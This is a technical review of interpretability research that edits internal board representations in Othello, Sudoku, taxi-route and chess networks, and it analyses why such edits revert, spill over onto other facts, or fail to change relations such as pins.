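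A linear probe on the residual stream after the sixth layer separated legal from illegal moves with 89.0% accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.94, meaning it ranked a random illegal move as more likely to be illegal than a random legal one 94% of the time. The other probe classified moves as legal, on an occupied square, on an empty square that flanked nothing, or legal only for the other player. Its accuracy was 77.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on occupied squares, with an F1 score of 0.64, which is surprising because this violation depends only on which squares are full.

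Since the network was trained only on legal games, the probes may partly detect that an illegal move is unfamiliar. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because the second probe also distinguishes between kinds of illegal moves.

These probes have a more practical limitation for disc edits, because they classify the move the network has just received, whereas a disc edit should change which moves are legal next. Testing that change would require a new probe that reads, for example, whether D1 is a legal next move.

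Cao and colleagues suggest future causal tests that push the activations towards each kind of violation. These tests would show whether the network uses the legality directions, but not whether it computes legality from the discs.

A network can represent that a board is impossible without acting on that information. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained small language models to play tic-tac-toe. Probes at every layer perfectly separated boards that can occur in a game from boards that can't, yet the models played ordinary legal moves on both. So even if editing a disc changed a legality probe's output, researchers would still need to check whether the predicted moves depend on the representation the probe reads.

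### Changing which rules apply

Chawla and colleagues edited the rules that their mixed-game networks apply and then read the board state from the networks. One of their variants, NoMidFlip, has the same placement rule as Othello, but a move flips only the two outermost discs in an enclosed line, so if it encloses three discs, the middle one keeps its colour. The same list of moves can therefore be legal in both games but leave different boards. A network trained on both games has to allow for either one until a move rules one out.

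A probe can identify which game is more likely with about 90% accuracy from layer 5 onwards. To change this representation, the team added the difference between the directions for the two games. This clearly shifted the predicted moves towards NoMidFlip at layer 5 but had little effect at other layers. But the outputs of the separate probes for the NoMidFlip board hardly changed, even on squares whose owner differs between the two games.

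Judging by its moves, the network has switched games, but the board probes show that its board has not switched. These results may be consistent, because probes can recover much of the NoMidFlip board before the edit, most accurately at layer 5. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network keeps both boards available and that the edit changes which one determines the moves, in which case the board would not need to change.

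They traced the choice between games to a short path from the layer 4 MLP through one attention head in layer 5 to the layer 5 MLP. They then steered the whole path and looked at moves legal in only one of the two games. Ordinary Othello's share of the probability on these moves fell from 0.48 to 0.01 when they steered towards NoMidFlip, and rose to 0.68 when they steered the other way. Steering a different head in layer 5 had no effect.

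The result was different for DelFlank, the variant in which flanked discs disappear. Out of 20 million random DelFlank games, the team expects only about 19 to still be legal in Othello after ten moves. When a list of moves fits both games, the network therefore treats it almost entirely as Othello. At layer 5, probes read about 99% of the Othello board correctly but only 67.1% of the DelFlank board.

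| Edit | Predicted moves | Reading of the other game's board |
|---|---|---|
| Towards NoMidFlip, layer 5 | clear shift | almost unchanged |
| Towards DelFlank, layer 2 | strong shift | rises from 67.1% to 77.4% |
| Towards DelFlank, layer 3 | strong shift | rises from 67.1% to 75.8% |

Here a single early edit changes a different set of facts several layers later. Unlike Baldwin's board readings, these figures are averages over many positions. The update is far from complete. If a fully rebuilt DelFlank board would read at about 99%, the layer 2 edit closes only about a third of the gap.

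The moves change more than this might suggest. The edit achieves about 75% of the possible improvement in predicting DelFlank moves early in the game, and about 30% by move 30. DelFlank moves don't have to flank anything, so a partly correct board may be enough to predict many of them.

Editing towards DelFlank at layer 5 has essentially no effect on the moves. Like Baldwin's turn edit, this edit has to be made early enough for later layers to recompute the board.

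### Similar tests outside Othello

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) studies a transformer trained to solve Sudoku. Its activations encode whether each row, column and 3×3 box already contains each digit, and linear probes read these facts perfectly in the middle layers. These facts determine which digits can go in an empty cell, because a digit must be missing from the cell's row, column and box.

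The team edited all three facts for one cell at a single layer, so that the network represented the correct digit as already present. The score for placing that digit fell by about 25 at layer 4, from an average of 16.8, and the network's first choice changed in 99% of cases. This test measured only the next placement. The team had probes for the possible digits in every cell but did not report the probes' outputs after the edit.

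Those readings would be hard to interpret, because the direction for "5 is possible in this cell" appears to be largely a combination of the directions for its row, column and box. For the same digit, the directions for two cells have a cosine similarity of about 0.33 if the cells share only a row, and about 0.65 if they share a row and a box. They are nearly unrelated if the cells share nothing. Editing "row 3 contains a 5" would therefore change the reading for every cell in row 3 through the overlap term α(w·d), before any later layer had run.

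The most systematic test used a network trained on random taxi routes through Manhattan. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found a direction in the network's activations for each of more than 4,500 intersections. They added the direction for one intersection, gave the network a move such as "north", and measured which intersection's direction grew most afterwards. The correct next intersection's direction grew most for 76.6% of streets and was in the top five for 93.3%.

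To get the right answer for both "north" and "east" from the same starting point, the network has to combine the edited position with the move. Nearby intersections have somewhat similar directions, but that similarity is the same whichever move follows, so overlap explains this result poorly.

In another version of the experiment, Beckmann and colleagues measured only the predicted move. They used a single edit at layer 11 to shift the taxi's represented position to a different intersection next to its destination. The network then predicted the right move from the new position in 93.0% of 200 cases, compared with none without the edit and 8.0% with random intersections.

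The network can also predict a legal move when it represents the position incorrectly. Intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions, so when the network confuses two of them, its next move is often still legal. A test that checked only whether the move was legal would miss many of these errors.

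## Edits that the network undoes and edits that spread too far

An edit can go wrong before any dependent fact comes into play. The edited disc may return to its old colour a layer later, or the edit may change other discs as well. Both faults can look like a failure to update. (Layer numbers below count from 1.)

### How a disc gets its old colour back

In Li and colleagues' C4 example, the flipped disc reverted to its old colour one layer later. They repeated the flip in later layers, and eventually the disc kept its new colour without further edits.

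The edit changes only the vector for the latest move, so twenty moves into a game, attention in the next layer can still draw on 19 unedited tokens. In the network from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, about 87% of the attention heads in layers 5 and 6 collect information from one player's moves, compared with about a quarter in the last two layers. After an edit at layer 4, two more layers therefore collect information from the list of moves.

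One remedy would be to edit the vectors of all tokens at a single layer, so that later layers have no unedited ones to use. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* predicts that someone will find a way to do this. In Othello, though, it isn't obvious what the vectors of earlier tokens should be edited to represent. The vector for move 5 encodes the board at move 5, when C4 may still have been empty.

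### Leftover information or self-repair

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues offer two explanations for why they had to edit several layers. Later layers may still use information that earlier layers left in the residual stream, which would counteract the edit. Or later layers may compensate for the change, an effect known as self-repair.

The idea of self-repair comes from work on language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that each call for a fact, such as the sport a named athlete plays. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, and measured how much every later layer added to the score of the original top answer with and without the replacement. After the replacement, a later attention layer often added more to that score, and late MLPs, which normally lower it,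 lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Knocking out a whole layer is not the same as changing one disc, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the effect exists for individual features. Their method carries over easily, however. For an edit αd to a disc, let w be the direction that reads "yours" against "mine". The gap between the readings in the edited and unedited runs is again the overlap of the edit with the probe plus the response of the later layers:

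α(w·d) + w·Δ

If leftover information is the only explanation, later layers write almost the same thing as they would without the edit, so w·Δ is close to zero and the gap stays the same size. If the network is repairing itself, the gap shrinks. Looking at the disc's colour can't show which explanation is right, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Positive readings mean "yours", the disc's real colour.

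| | No edit | Edit, layer 6 writes as usual | Edit, layer 6 compensates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading after layer 5 | +3 | −2 | −2 |
| Layer 6 adds | +4 | +4 | +8 |
| Reading after layer 6 | +7 | +2 | +6 |
| Gap from the unedited run | | 5 | 1 |

In both edited runs, the disc is "yours" again after layer 6. In the middle column, the edit does not change layer 6's output and is too small to outweigh it.

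None of the Othello experiments described here reports this comparison, but some of their results are relevant. The most useful come from Baldwin's whole-board overwrites, which replace the latest move's entire residual-stream vector and so leave none of the original in it. When he made them in early layers, the network's representation of the board still mostly reverted to the real one. The information must have come through attention to earlier tokens, so leftovers in the edited vector can't be the only cause of reversion. The result doesn't require self-repair either, because those layers collect the moves even without an edit.

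Some single edits persist. After searching for the best strength, Brodjian and colleagues got nearly the same score from one well-chosen edit as from repeated edits. This fits better with later layers adding their usual output, because a large enough edit would then survive. If later layers almost fully compensated for the edit, one edit should do much worse than five.

Baldwin also turned empty squares into occupied ones by editing a single layer, and the predictions were nearly ideal even though the move list contained no moves on those squares. In its first layer, the network computes which squares are empty, but it keeps refining the discs' colours for several more layers. Emptiness should therefore be easier to overwrite than colour, which later layers keep rewriting. This might also be why Nanda and colleagues had fewer errors when they erased discs than when they flipped them.

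### Layers that cancel each other

Later layers could also undo an edit without using the moves. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers write in seven families of language models. In five of them, each layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote, and the two vectors have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When the team doubled a layer's output, the next layer's output opposed it more strongly.

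They also worked out which directions a layer cancels. For a small edit αd along one of the layer's characteristic directions, the layer adds roughly λαd in response, which leaves

(1 + λ)αd

A layer removes the edit completely at λ = −1, leaves it unchanged at λ = 0, and increases it by half at λ = 0.5. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the λ values for the strongest parts of the earlier layer's output clustered around −1 and 0.5. The later layer therefore removes some of what it receives and strengthens the rest. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this directly.

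Cancelling would shrink the gap between the edited and unedited runs, just as self-repair does. To tell them apart, a researcher could push the network's representation of a disc further towards the colour the disc already has. A layer that cancels whatever the previous one added would weaken this edit too, while a layer that repairs errors would have nothing to repair.

Cancelling is an unlikely cause of reversion in Othello-GPT. Patrawala's team did not find cancelling in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suspects that training with dropout prevented it. Othello-GPT has the same design as GPT-2 and was also trained with dropout.

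### Where a single edit works

Later layers can undo an edit made too early, and an edit made after the network has worked out the legal moves comes too late. Like earlier studies, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* links the first five layers to the board and the sixth and seventh to legal moves. An edit after layer 4 or 5 therefore comes when the network has worked out most of the board but not yet the legal moves. Baldwin's overwrites worked best at these two points, although his probes read the board most accurately one layer later.

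*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* used a different test to find where edits work. The researchers gave the network one of two possible next moves, then replaced the activations at a single layer with ones built to represent the board after the other move. If the edit works, the network's scores for the following move should resemble those it gives when it receives the other move. Averaged over 50 games, the scores were similar mainly when the edit was made in the middle layers and early in the game. Edits in the last two layers had almost no effect, even though the probes there classified 99.5% of squares correctly.

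The team suggests that late in a game the network may rely on surface statistics instead of the board. Nanda and colleagues' edits after move 30 are evidence against this, because they removed most of the errors. However, those edits covered many layers, and late in the game more unedited tokens can counteract a single edit (39 at move 40, compared with nine at move 10).

The same study trained smaller networks. One with four layers and a single attention head responded to edits much like the full eight-layer network. A one-layer network also encoded the board, and probes read it about as accurately as they did from the larger network's first layer, but editing the encoding did not change the moves as expected. The paper concludes that this network represents the board without using it.

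That conclusion may be too strong. If the edit replaces the output of the only layer, as the paper's description suggests, there is no later layer to process the change. The network could still use the board inside that layer, with attention gathering information about the discs and the MLP turning it into moves. An edit between attention and the MLP would test this.

The window of layers where an edit works can also come much later. Nagar and Tan took pairs of tic-tac-toe boards with different best moves and copied the activations from one board into the other, at the position where the model gives its answer. At layer 25 of 28, the model switched to the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without the copy and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. The same copy at layers 13, 17 and 21 changed nothing. Perhaps the answer position does not yet hold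 the board in those layers, or later layers read it again from the prompt. By layer 25 the copied vector may already contain the chosen move, so this result is weaker evidence that the model computes its move from an edited board.

### An edit that fades as the board recovers

Baldwin trained another network on games that were each artificially biased towards one corner of the board. The player chose the legal move nearest that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. A probe identified the favoured corner, which he calls the player type, with up to 99% accuracy. Much of this accuracy could come from the disc positions, since discs pile up in the favoured corner. Probes on the network trained without bias reached 93%.

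Editing the player type mostly failed. An edit at one layer did not change the final moves. When Baldwin repeated the edit at several layers, a move towards the top right became the most probable in a game where a move towards the top left had been, but the top-left move stayed more probable than the other legal moves. He found no edit strength that reversed the preference from top left to bottom right. Stronger edits made all moves, legal or illegal, about equally probable.

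The board probes suggest why. The player-type edit disturbed the network's representation of the board before any later layer had run, so the direction for player type must overlap with the directions for many discs. Over the following layers, the representation returned to the real board, and the network returned to its usual moves. When Baldwin edited whose turn it was, the board representation was unaffected at first and then changed to match the new turn. The network seems to compute the board from the turn, but not from the player type. It may instead work out the player's favoured corner from the discs or the moves, in which case restoring the board would also restore the preference. Baldwin does not report the player-type probe's reading in later layers, which would show whether this happened.

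### How one edit leaks into another fact

Overlap between directions is the simplest cause of spillover. Let w₁ and w₂ be the probe directions for two facts, each of length 1, with an angle θ between them. Adding αw₁ to the activations changes the two readings by

w₁·(αw₁) = α
w₂·(αw₁) = α cos θ

If the directions are at right angles, cos θ is zero and the edit doesn't change the other reading. If cos θ is 0.3 and α is 5, the other reading moves by 1.5, which is enough to flip a fact with a margin of 1 but only makes a fact with a margin of 6 less certain.

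Baldwin's edit to A1 spread enough to flip the disc on B2, the diagonally adjacent square, and the network's moves then matched the wrongly changed board. He found that, across the whole board, the directions for neighbouring squares are more alike than those for distant ones.

In Karvonen's example, deleting the pawn on c2 left the other pawns less distinct but still in place. This would happen if the directions for pawns on different squares shared a "pawn" component, because subtracting one direction would then lower the reading for every other pawn. If so, the readings for knights and bishops should fall less, but his picture shows only pawns.

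Leaks from several edits also add up. If ten edited discs each have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with the same neighbour, and all ten edits push it the same way, the neighbour's reading changes as much as if the researcher had edited it directly. Baldwin considers edits to ten or more discs infeasible with this method. The usual fixes for reversion make leakage worse, because a stronger edit leaks more and a repeated edit can leak again at every layer.

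### Removing the overlap

A researcher can subtract the part of the edit that leaks:

d = w₁ − (cos θ)w₂

Adding a multiple of d leaves the second reading unchanged, because w₂·d = 0. It also changes the first reading less, since w₁·d = 1 − cos²θ, so the multiple must be about 10% larger when cos θ = 0.3 and more than five times as large when cos θ = 0.9. The same method extends to every square, as long as the directions are independent of one another.

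Othello-GPT's residual stream has enough dimensions for a linear edit to set each square's reading separately. Telling three states apart takes two independent directions per square, or 128 for the board, and the stream has 512 dimensions. Karvonen's chess networks also have 512, but telling thirteen states apart takes twelve directions per square, or 768 in all. Excluding pawns on the first and last ranks, where they can never stand, still leaves 736. The directions therefore can't all be independent, and no linear edit can set every reading separately.

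The overlap might also come from the probe rather than the network. Neighbouring discs often have the same colour, so a probe trained for accuracy may use B2 to predict A1 even if the network stores them separately. Baldwin could not tell whether the overlap came from the probe or the network.

Lee and colleagues partly answer this with a factored probe, which learns a vector r for each square and a vector f for each state. They measured how well the distance between two squares, in rows and columns, explains the similarity of their vectors. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, which they built from real game boards using a separate random vector for each combination of square and state.

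| Probe trained on | Variation in similarity explained by distance |
|---|---|
| Othello-GPT's activations | 54% |
| Random vectors, boards from real games | 24% |
| Boards with random colours | 3% |

Regularities in the boards are enough to make a probe represent neighbouring squares somewhat similarly, as Baldwin suspected. The much higher figure for Othello-GPT suggests that its activations also contain some of this structure. The measurement is of the square vectors in the factored probe, so it does not show how much of the overlap between A1 and B2 comes from each source.

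Knowing this structure does not by itself make edits cleaner. The factored probe scores state c on square s as r_s·B·f_c, where B is a table that the probe computes from the activations. To change square s from state a to state b, the edit adds r_s(f_b − f_a)ᵀ to B. This changes the score for state c on another square t by

(r_t·r_s)((f_b − f_a)·f_c)

which is zero for every state only if the two squares' vectors are at right angles. Lee and colleagues mostly use 52 numbers per square vector, and 64 vectors in 52 dimensions can't all be at right angles to one another.

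The factored form may still help, because its state vectors separate "empty or occupied" from "mine or yours" along two different axes. A colour flip should therefore do little to make neighbouring squares look empty. Lee and colleagues' count of wrong moves can't confirm this, because it was close to zero for both ordinary and factored edits. To show that factored edits are cleaner, they would have to read the other squares after each kind of edit. They do not claim that the network itself stores squares and colours separately.

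### A flawed edit or a flawed network

In the A1 example, the edit caused the error. The network applied the rules correctly to the position it represented, but anyone counting wrong moves would have recorded the result as a failure to update.

If the fault were in the network and not the edit, the probes would show the intended board at every layer from the edit to the output, with no other disc changed, but the moves would still be wrong. If a real game can reach the edited board, the researcher can also run the network on the moves of that game. If the network makes the same mistake there, the fault is in how it applies the rules. If it makes the mistake only after the edit, the edited activations probably differ from natural ones in a way the probes don't detect.

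Brodjian and colleagues found that one editing method can succeed where another fails. In their version of Othello, which has adjacent placement and no flips, single-disc edits generally failed. Without flips, the number of moves fixes how many discs each colour has, so changing just one disc creates a board that no game can reach. The network may have been unable to handle such boards.

To check, the team switched two discs of opposite colours at once, which keeps the number of each colour the same. Their inverse map, the small network that turns a board into activations, had failed on single discs but succeeded on the pairs that a real game could produce. This seemed to support the suspicion, but when they fitted the map only to the point in the game where they made the edit, it changed single discs successfully too, even though no game could reach the resulting boards. The network could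 therefore respond to an impossible board when the edit supplied activations that represented it properly.

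## Editing attacks, threats and pins in chess networks

Most of the edits so far changed what stands on one square, but an attack or a pin involves several squares. For example, whether a rook on e8 pins a knight on e4 also depends on where the knight's king stands and whether other pieces stand between them. Researchers have found signs of such facts inside chess networks, but they have rarely edited one directly, and no published experiment appears to edit a pin by itself.

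### Why a relation is harder to edit than a piece

Leela has a separate residual stream for each square, so the vector for e8 is the obvious place to look for a rook on e8. If that rook pins a knight to the king, the pin could be stored on the knight's square, the rook's, the king's, or several of these. Editing one copy may leave the others unchanged.

Leela can also recompute a pin after an edit removes it. Jenner and colleagues found attention heads whose patterns follow the moves of one type of piece. Of the network's 360 heads, they counted 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks, spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers. If an edit removes the pin in layer 5 but leaves the rook, knight and king in place, those pieces still imply the pin, and a rook head in layer 6 may connect the same squares again. An edited disc in Othello-GPT can revert for a similar reason, because the earlier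 moves still imply its old colour.

The usual standard for a coherent update also cannot be applied, because no board matches the edit. If the king is on e1, the knight on e4 and an enemy rook on e8, with nothing else between them, the knight is always pinned. A researcher therefore has to separate the facts that follow from the pin, such as the knight's legal moves, which should change, from those that produce it, such as the rook's presence, which should stay the same.

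### Copying in one square from an altered board

Activation patching does not require finding a direction for a relation. Jenner and colleagues take a puzzle that Leela solves and make one small change to the board by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. They run Leela on both boards. Then they run it on the original board again, but replace one square's vector after one layer with the corresponding vector from the altered board, and measure how far the log odds of the correct move fall.

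Each change is chosen to have subtle consequences. It must reduce Leela's probability for the correct move to below 10%, but barely affect how a much smaller network rates that move. The 22,500 puzzles are also ones that Leela solves and the small network doesn't.

In one example, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate from h4. The altered board differs on h6. In early layers, copying in the vector for h6 has the largest effect. In middle layers the most important square is h4, where the rook will land two moves later, and in late layers it is g6, where the knight moves first. The averages over all puzzles follow the same order. At layer 10 of Leela's layers, which are numbered from 0 to 14, patching the square where the third move lands (counting both players' moves) lowers the log odds by 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to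 13%. Apart from the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the most influential square in each puzzle lowers the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The first stage amounts to an exact edit of a piece. Before any attention has run, the two boards' vectors differ only where the boards do, so copying in those vectors gives Leela the altered board. The same copy has less effect later in the network, presumably because other squares already hold results computed from the original board, which the edit leaves in place.

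Patching doesn't show which consequences the vector for h4 encodes. It may encode that the rook can go there, that the rook would give check from there, or that no black piece guards the square. Copying the vector changes all of these together.

Jenner and colleagues also found that head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12) carries information from the later move to the current one. An attention entry is the weight with which one square draws on another. In this head, the landing square of the first move often draws heavily on that of the third. Setting the entry for that pair of squares to zero lowers the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together has a much smaller effect.

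Another of their experiments comes closer to editing attacks. They stop the heads for one type of piece from using information from the square where that piece will land on the third move, but keep the link between that square and the piece's starting square. In the example, Leela can still represent the rook's move to h4, but the rook heads can't pass on what the rook would attack from there, including the black king. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, this lowers the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases. Doing the same to heads for other pieces has little effect. The attacks from that square therefore affect Leela's choice of move, but the experiment removes all of them together.

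*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* shows that these routes depend on the kind of puzzle. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures on the first move's landing square and the third move lands elsewhere. If all three moves land on different squares, no single head stands out. L12H12 is also more important in puzzles that end in checkmate. L12H17, another head in the same layer, plays a similar role in many puzzles that don't. Patching the fifth move's landing square affects most types of five-move puzzle, and patching the seventh move's landing square has a small effect.

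The same study looked at about 600 positions in which Leela has two leading candidate moves. Patching the landing square of the third move in one line of play often makes the first move of the other line more probable. Leela therefore seems to track the consequences of both lines, so editing an attack in one line could change the move Leela chooses without affecting the other line.

### Steering Leela to accept more threats

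Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, study puzzles that Leela solves in a middle layer but gets wrong in its output. They read the middle layers with a logit lens adapted to Leela. The look-ahead route still works in these "forgotten" puzzles. In 61.6% of them, cutting the single entry in L12H12 does more damage than cutting the head's other 4,095 entries. Of the solutions, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaces the solution with a quiet move. The team suspected that Leela's last layers favour safety.

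To test this, they used scoring terms from Stockfish 8, an older version of the chess engine, which rate features of a position such as king safety and the opponent's threats. Let Δc_m be the change in one of these scores after move m, with positive values meaning an improvement for the player. The *concept preference* at layer ℓ is the average change over all legal moves, weighted by their probabilities:

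Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · Δc_m

Here π_ℓ(m) is the probability of move m under the logit lens at layer ℓ. Suppose a position has two legal moves, a safe one that improves the opponent-threat score by 40 and a sacrifice that worsens it by 60. If the safe move has a probability of 70%, the preference is 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60 = +10. If the probabilities are reversed, the preference is −30, even though the board and the threats on it are the same.

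The team then finds the direction in the activations that most increases this preference in the final output, and adds or subtracts it:

h′ = h ± α · g · E‖h‖ / ‖g‖, with g = E[∇_h Δc_L]

The vector h contains the activations at the chosen layer, Δc_L is the preference in Leela's final output, and g is the gradient of Δc_L averaged over ordinary positions. The fraction scales the edit to the typical length of h, so a strength of 0.5 makes the edit half that length.

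Steering against the opponent-threat preference at layer 13 worked best. It raised the share of puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with the strength chosen on one half of the puzzles and tested on the other. At the best strength for the full set of 10,000, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had failed without steering, but failed 129 it had solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of a separate set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles. Steering along random directions did much worse. Steering against the threat preference also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so it does more than recover answers Leela had already found.

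This edit changes which moves Leela prefers, but it may not change whether Leela represents a given piece as attacked. Stockfish computes every Δc_m from the real board, so those values stay fixed and the gradient measures only how the move probabilities change. The direction g therefore points towards activations that favour moves which reduce threats. It is averaged over many positions, so it can't single out the knight on e4 or the rook attacking it. After steering, Leela could still represent every attack correctly but take more risks. Researchers would need a separate probe for attacked pieces to find out whether its representation of attacks had changed.

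### Attacks and pins that researchers can read

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained such probes on Maia-2, a network that predicts the moves of human players at a given rating. Their probes cover 172 facts. For each square, one probe detects whether the player to move has a piece there with more attackers than defenders, and another detects the same for the opponent. Ten more detect whether either side has a pawn, knight, bishop, rook or queen pinned to its king. Average accuracy over all 172 is about 96%, against 50% for guessing. The knight probes detect that a knight is pinned, but not which one.

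They then changed how the network responded to these facts, using positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features associated with the relevant fact and multiplied them by factors of 2 to 20. At the lowest ratings, this raised the rate at which the network chose the best move from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The average accuracy of the probes changed by less than one percentage point.

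So the moves improved greatly, while the probes detected attacks and pins about as well as before. In another experiment, Jiao and colleagues retrained only the layer that turns the final activations into moves, and the low-rating figure rose to 82.8%, so the activations already contained the information needed for a better move. Neither experiment makes the network represent a real threat as absent. Amplification can't easily create a false threat either, because multiplying an inactive feature by 20 still gives zero.

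Earlier evidence from the chess network AlphaZero is less specific. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes linear probes that imperfectly predict Stockfish's overall threat score. That score combines which threats exist with how serious each one is. A probe can fail because AlphaZero's evaluation of the threats differs from Stockfish's, or because AlphaZero encodes them in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A definite fact, such as whether a knight is pinned, is a better target for an edit.

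*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) also reports related features in Leela, found with sparse autoencoders. Its hand-picked examples seem to concern protected pieces and rook threats. The apparent rook-threat feature is active in one example on a square where a rook should go to give check, and in another on a knight that a rook should capture. It may therefore represent a good rook move as much as an attack.

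*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports features for forks and pins in networks with one token per square. It also shows how attention from White's rook on c1 can pick out a pinned black knight on c5. One part of the attention score highlights important pieces, another highlights squares a rook's move away from c1, and their sum favors the knight's square. This shows how a network can combine separate facts into a relation, but the network could pick out the knight as a good target without representing that it can't move.

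Because relations are hard to change inside the network, researchers sometimes change them on the board. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) takes positions where a knight forks the king and queen and moves the enemy king to a nearby safe square, which removes the check but leaves the queen under attack. This gives the network a consistent position, which an internal edit may not. However, moving the king can change many other facts besides the check.

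### Adding a rook's protection to a square

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) come closest to directly editing an attack. They break down the attention and MLP layers of a newer version of Leela into sparse features, then add or remove individual features and follow the effects.

In Lin and colleagues' main example, White can give checkmate by capturing the pawn on h7 with the queen. Black has a rook on f7, but Black's own knight on g7 stands between the rook and the pawn, so the rook protects the knight but not the pawn. A feature in layer 0 marks squares that an opposing rook covers along its rank, and it is active on g7 but not on h7. Without moving any pieces, they copy its activation from g7 to h7, so that the network represents the pawn as protected too.

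| Feature on h7 | Layer | Change after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Opposing knight blocks the rook's protection | 1 | −100% |
| Queen can check near the king with diagonal support | 1 | −100% |
| Target square for the queen | 8 | −100% |
| Capturing a pawn here gives check | 13 | −14.8% |
| Queen or rook can give checkmate here | 13 | −31.5% |

The probability of the mating move falls from 28.75% to 9.32%. If the rook covers h7, the knight can't be blocking it, and the first row shows the feature for the blocking knight switching off even though the edit doesn't touch the knight.

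The update is incomplete, though. If the rook protected h7, it could capture the queen there, so White's move should become very unlikely. Yet the checkmate feature in layer 13 keeps more than two-thirds of its activation. Later layers may have computed from the pieces that the rook's path is still blocked. Some of the early changes may also come directly from overlap between the copied feature's direction and the directions that layer 1 reads, with no further computation. Because the method keeps only the 30 strongest features on each square, a feature that drops to 31st place is recorded as falling by 100%. The result comes from a single position, so it shows that editing a relation can partly succeed, but not how often.

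Editing a piece works much better in the same position. Lin and colleagues removed the feature for White's pawn on g2, also in layer 0, and compared the result with that of taking the pawn off the board.

| Move | Original board | Pawn taken off the board | Pawn feature removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes h7, checkmate | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| Pawn takes g7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Queen takes d7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

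With the g2 pawn feature removed, the network's probabilities are close to those for a real board without the pawn. The pawn protects White's queen on h3, and the edit also reduces a feature on that square by 37%. That feature concerns queen exchanges and tends to be more active when the queen is protected, so the change is in the right direction. Comparing it with the same feature on the board without the pawn would show whether the change is also the right size.

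Lin and colleagues also found that Leela stores some attacks several times. White's bishop on d3 supports the queen's capture on h7, and three features in layers 1, 7 and 8 carry this information from d3 to h7. Their output directions are very similar (cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.97). When the team stopped all three from drawing on d3, the probability of the mating move fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution reduced it to 0.7%, but that edit adds an opposite signal as well as removing the bishop's support. The small drop from the first edit suggests that other features carry the same information, so a pin edit that changes one feature in one layer could easily fail.

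### A test that changes only the pin

A decisive experiment would use the position with a white king on e1, a white knight on e4 and a black rook on e8. It would remove the pin on the knight from the network's activations without changing how they represent the three pieces.

The first step is to find where the network stores the pin. A black pawn on e6 would block the rook and free the knight, so a researcher can run Leela with and without this pawn and copy the vector for e4 from the run with the pawn into the run without it, layer by layer. If the knight's moves become more probable, that vector probably holds information about the pin. It may also hold information about the pawn, so this test locates the pin but doesn't separate it from the pawn.

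The next step is to train a probe for "the knight on e4 is pinned". The training positions should break the pin in several ways, with the rook on another file, another piece in between, or the king off the e-file. If the rook's position were the only difference, the probe could learn to detect the rook instead. The researcher then removes from the pin direction any overlap with the directions for the three pieces, and subtracts the remainder once, at a layer where the pin is present. The researcher uses a second probe, trained on different positions, to check for the pin at every later layer.

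The size of the effect needs a reference. Let s be the average score of the knight's moves, before the network turns scores into probabilities. Then

r = (s_edited − s_pinned) / (s_free − s_pinned)

is 0 if the edit does nothing and 1 if the knight's moves score as highly as they do on a real board where the knight is free. Reading three other facts as well would distinguish the main outcomes:

| Explanation | Pin in later layers | Knight's moves | Rook on e8 | White in check |
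|---|---|---|---|---|
| The moves depend on the edited pin | absent | rise | present | no |
| Later layers work out the pin again | returns | stay low | present | no |
| The moves depend on something else | absent | stay low | present | no |
| The edit weakened the rook | absent | rise | fades | no |
| The edit weakened the knight | absent | stay low | present | yes |

The knight should still block the rook after the edit, so if the check reading shows White's king in check, the edit has probably removed the knight along with the pin. The rook reading distinguishes the first row from the fourth, where the knight's moves become more likely for the wrong reason. Two controls test the edit itself. The same edit should do little on a board where the knight is already free, and a random edit of the same length shouldn't free a pinned knight.

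In Leela, the researcher has to read the knight's scores before the mask removes illegal moves. But if training used the same mask, Leela never had to learn to give illegal moves low scores, so the researcher would first have to check that pinned knights' moves score lower than free knights' moves. The networks that Karvonen trained on written games don't have this problem, because they have to learn from the text which moves are legal.

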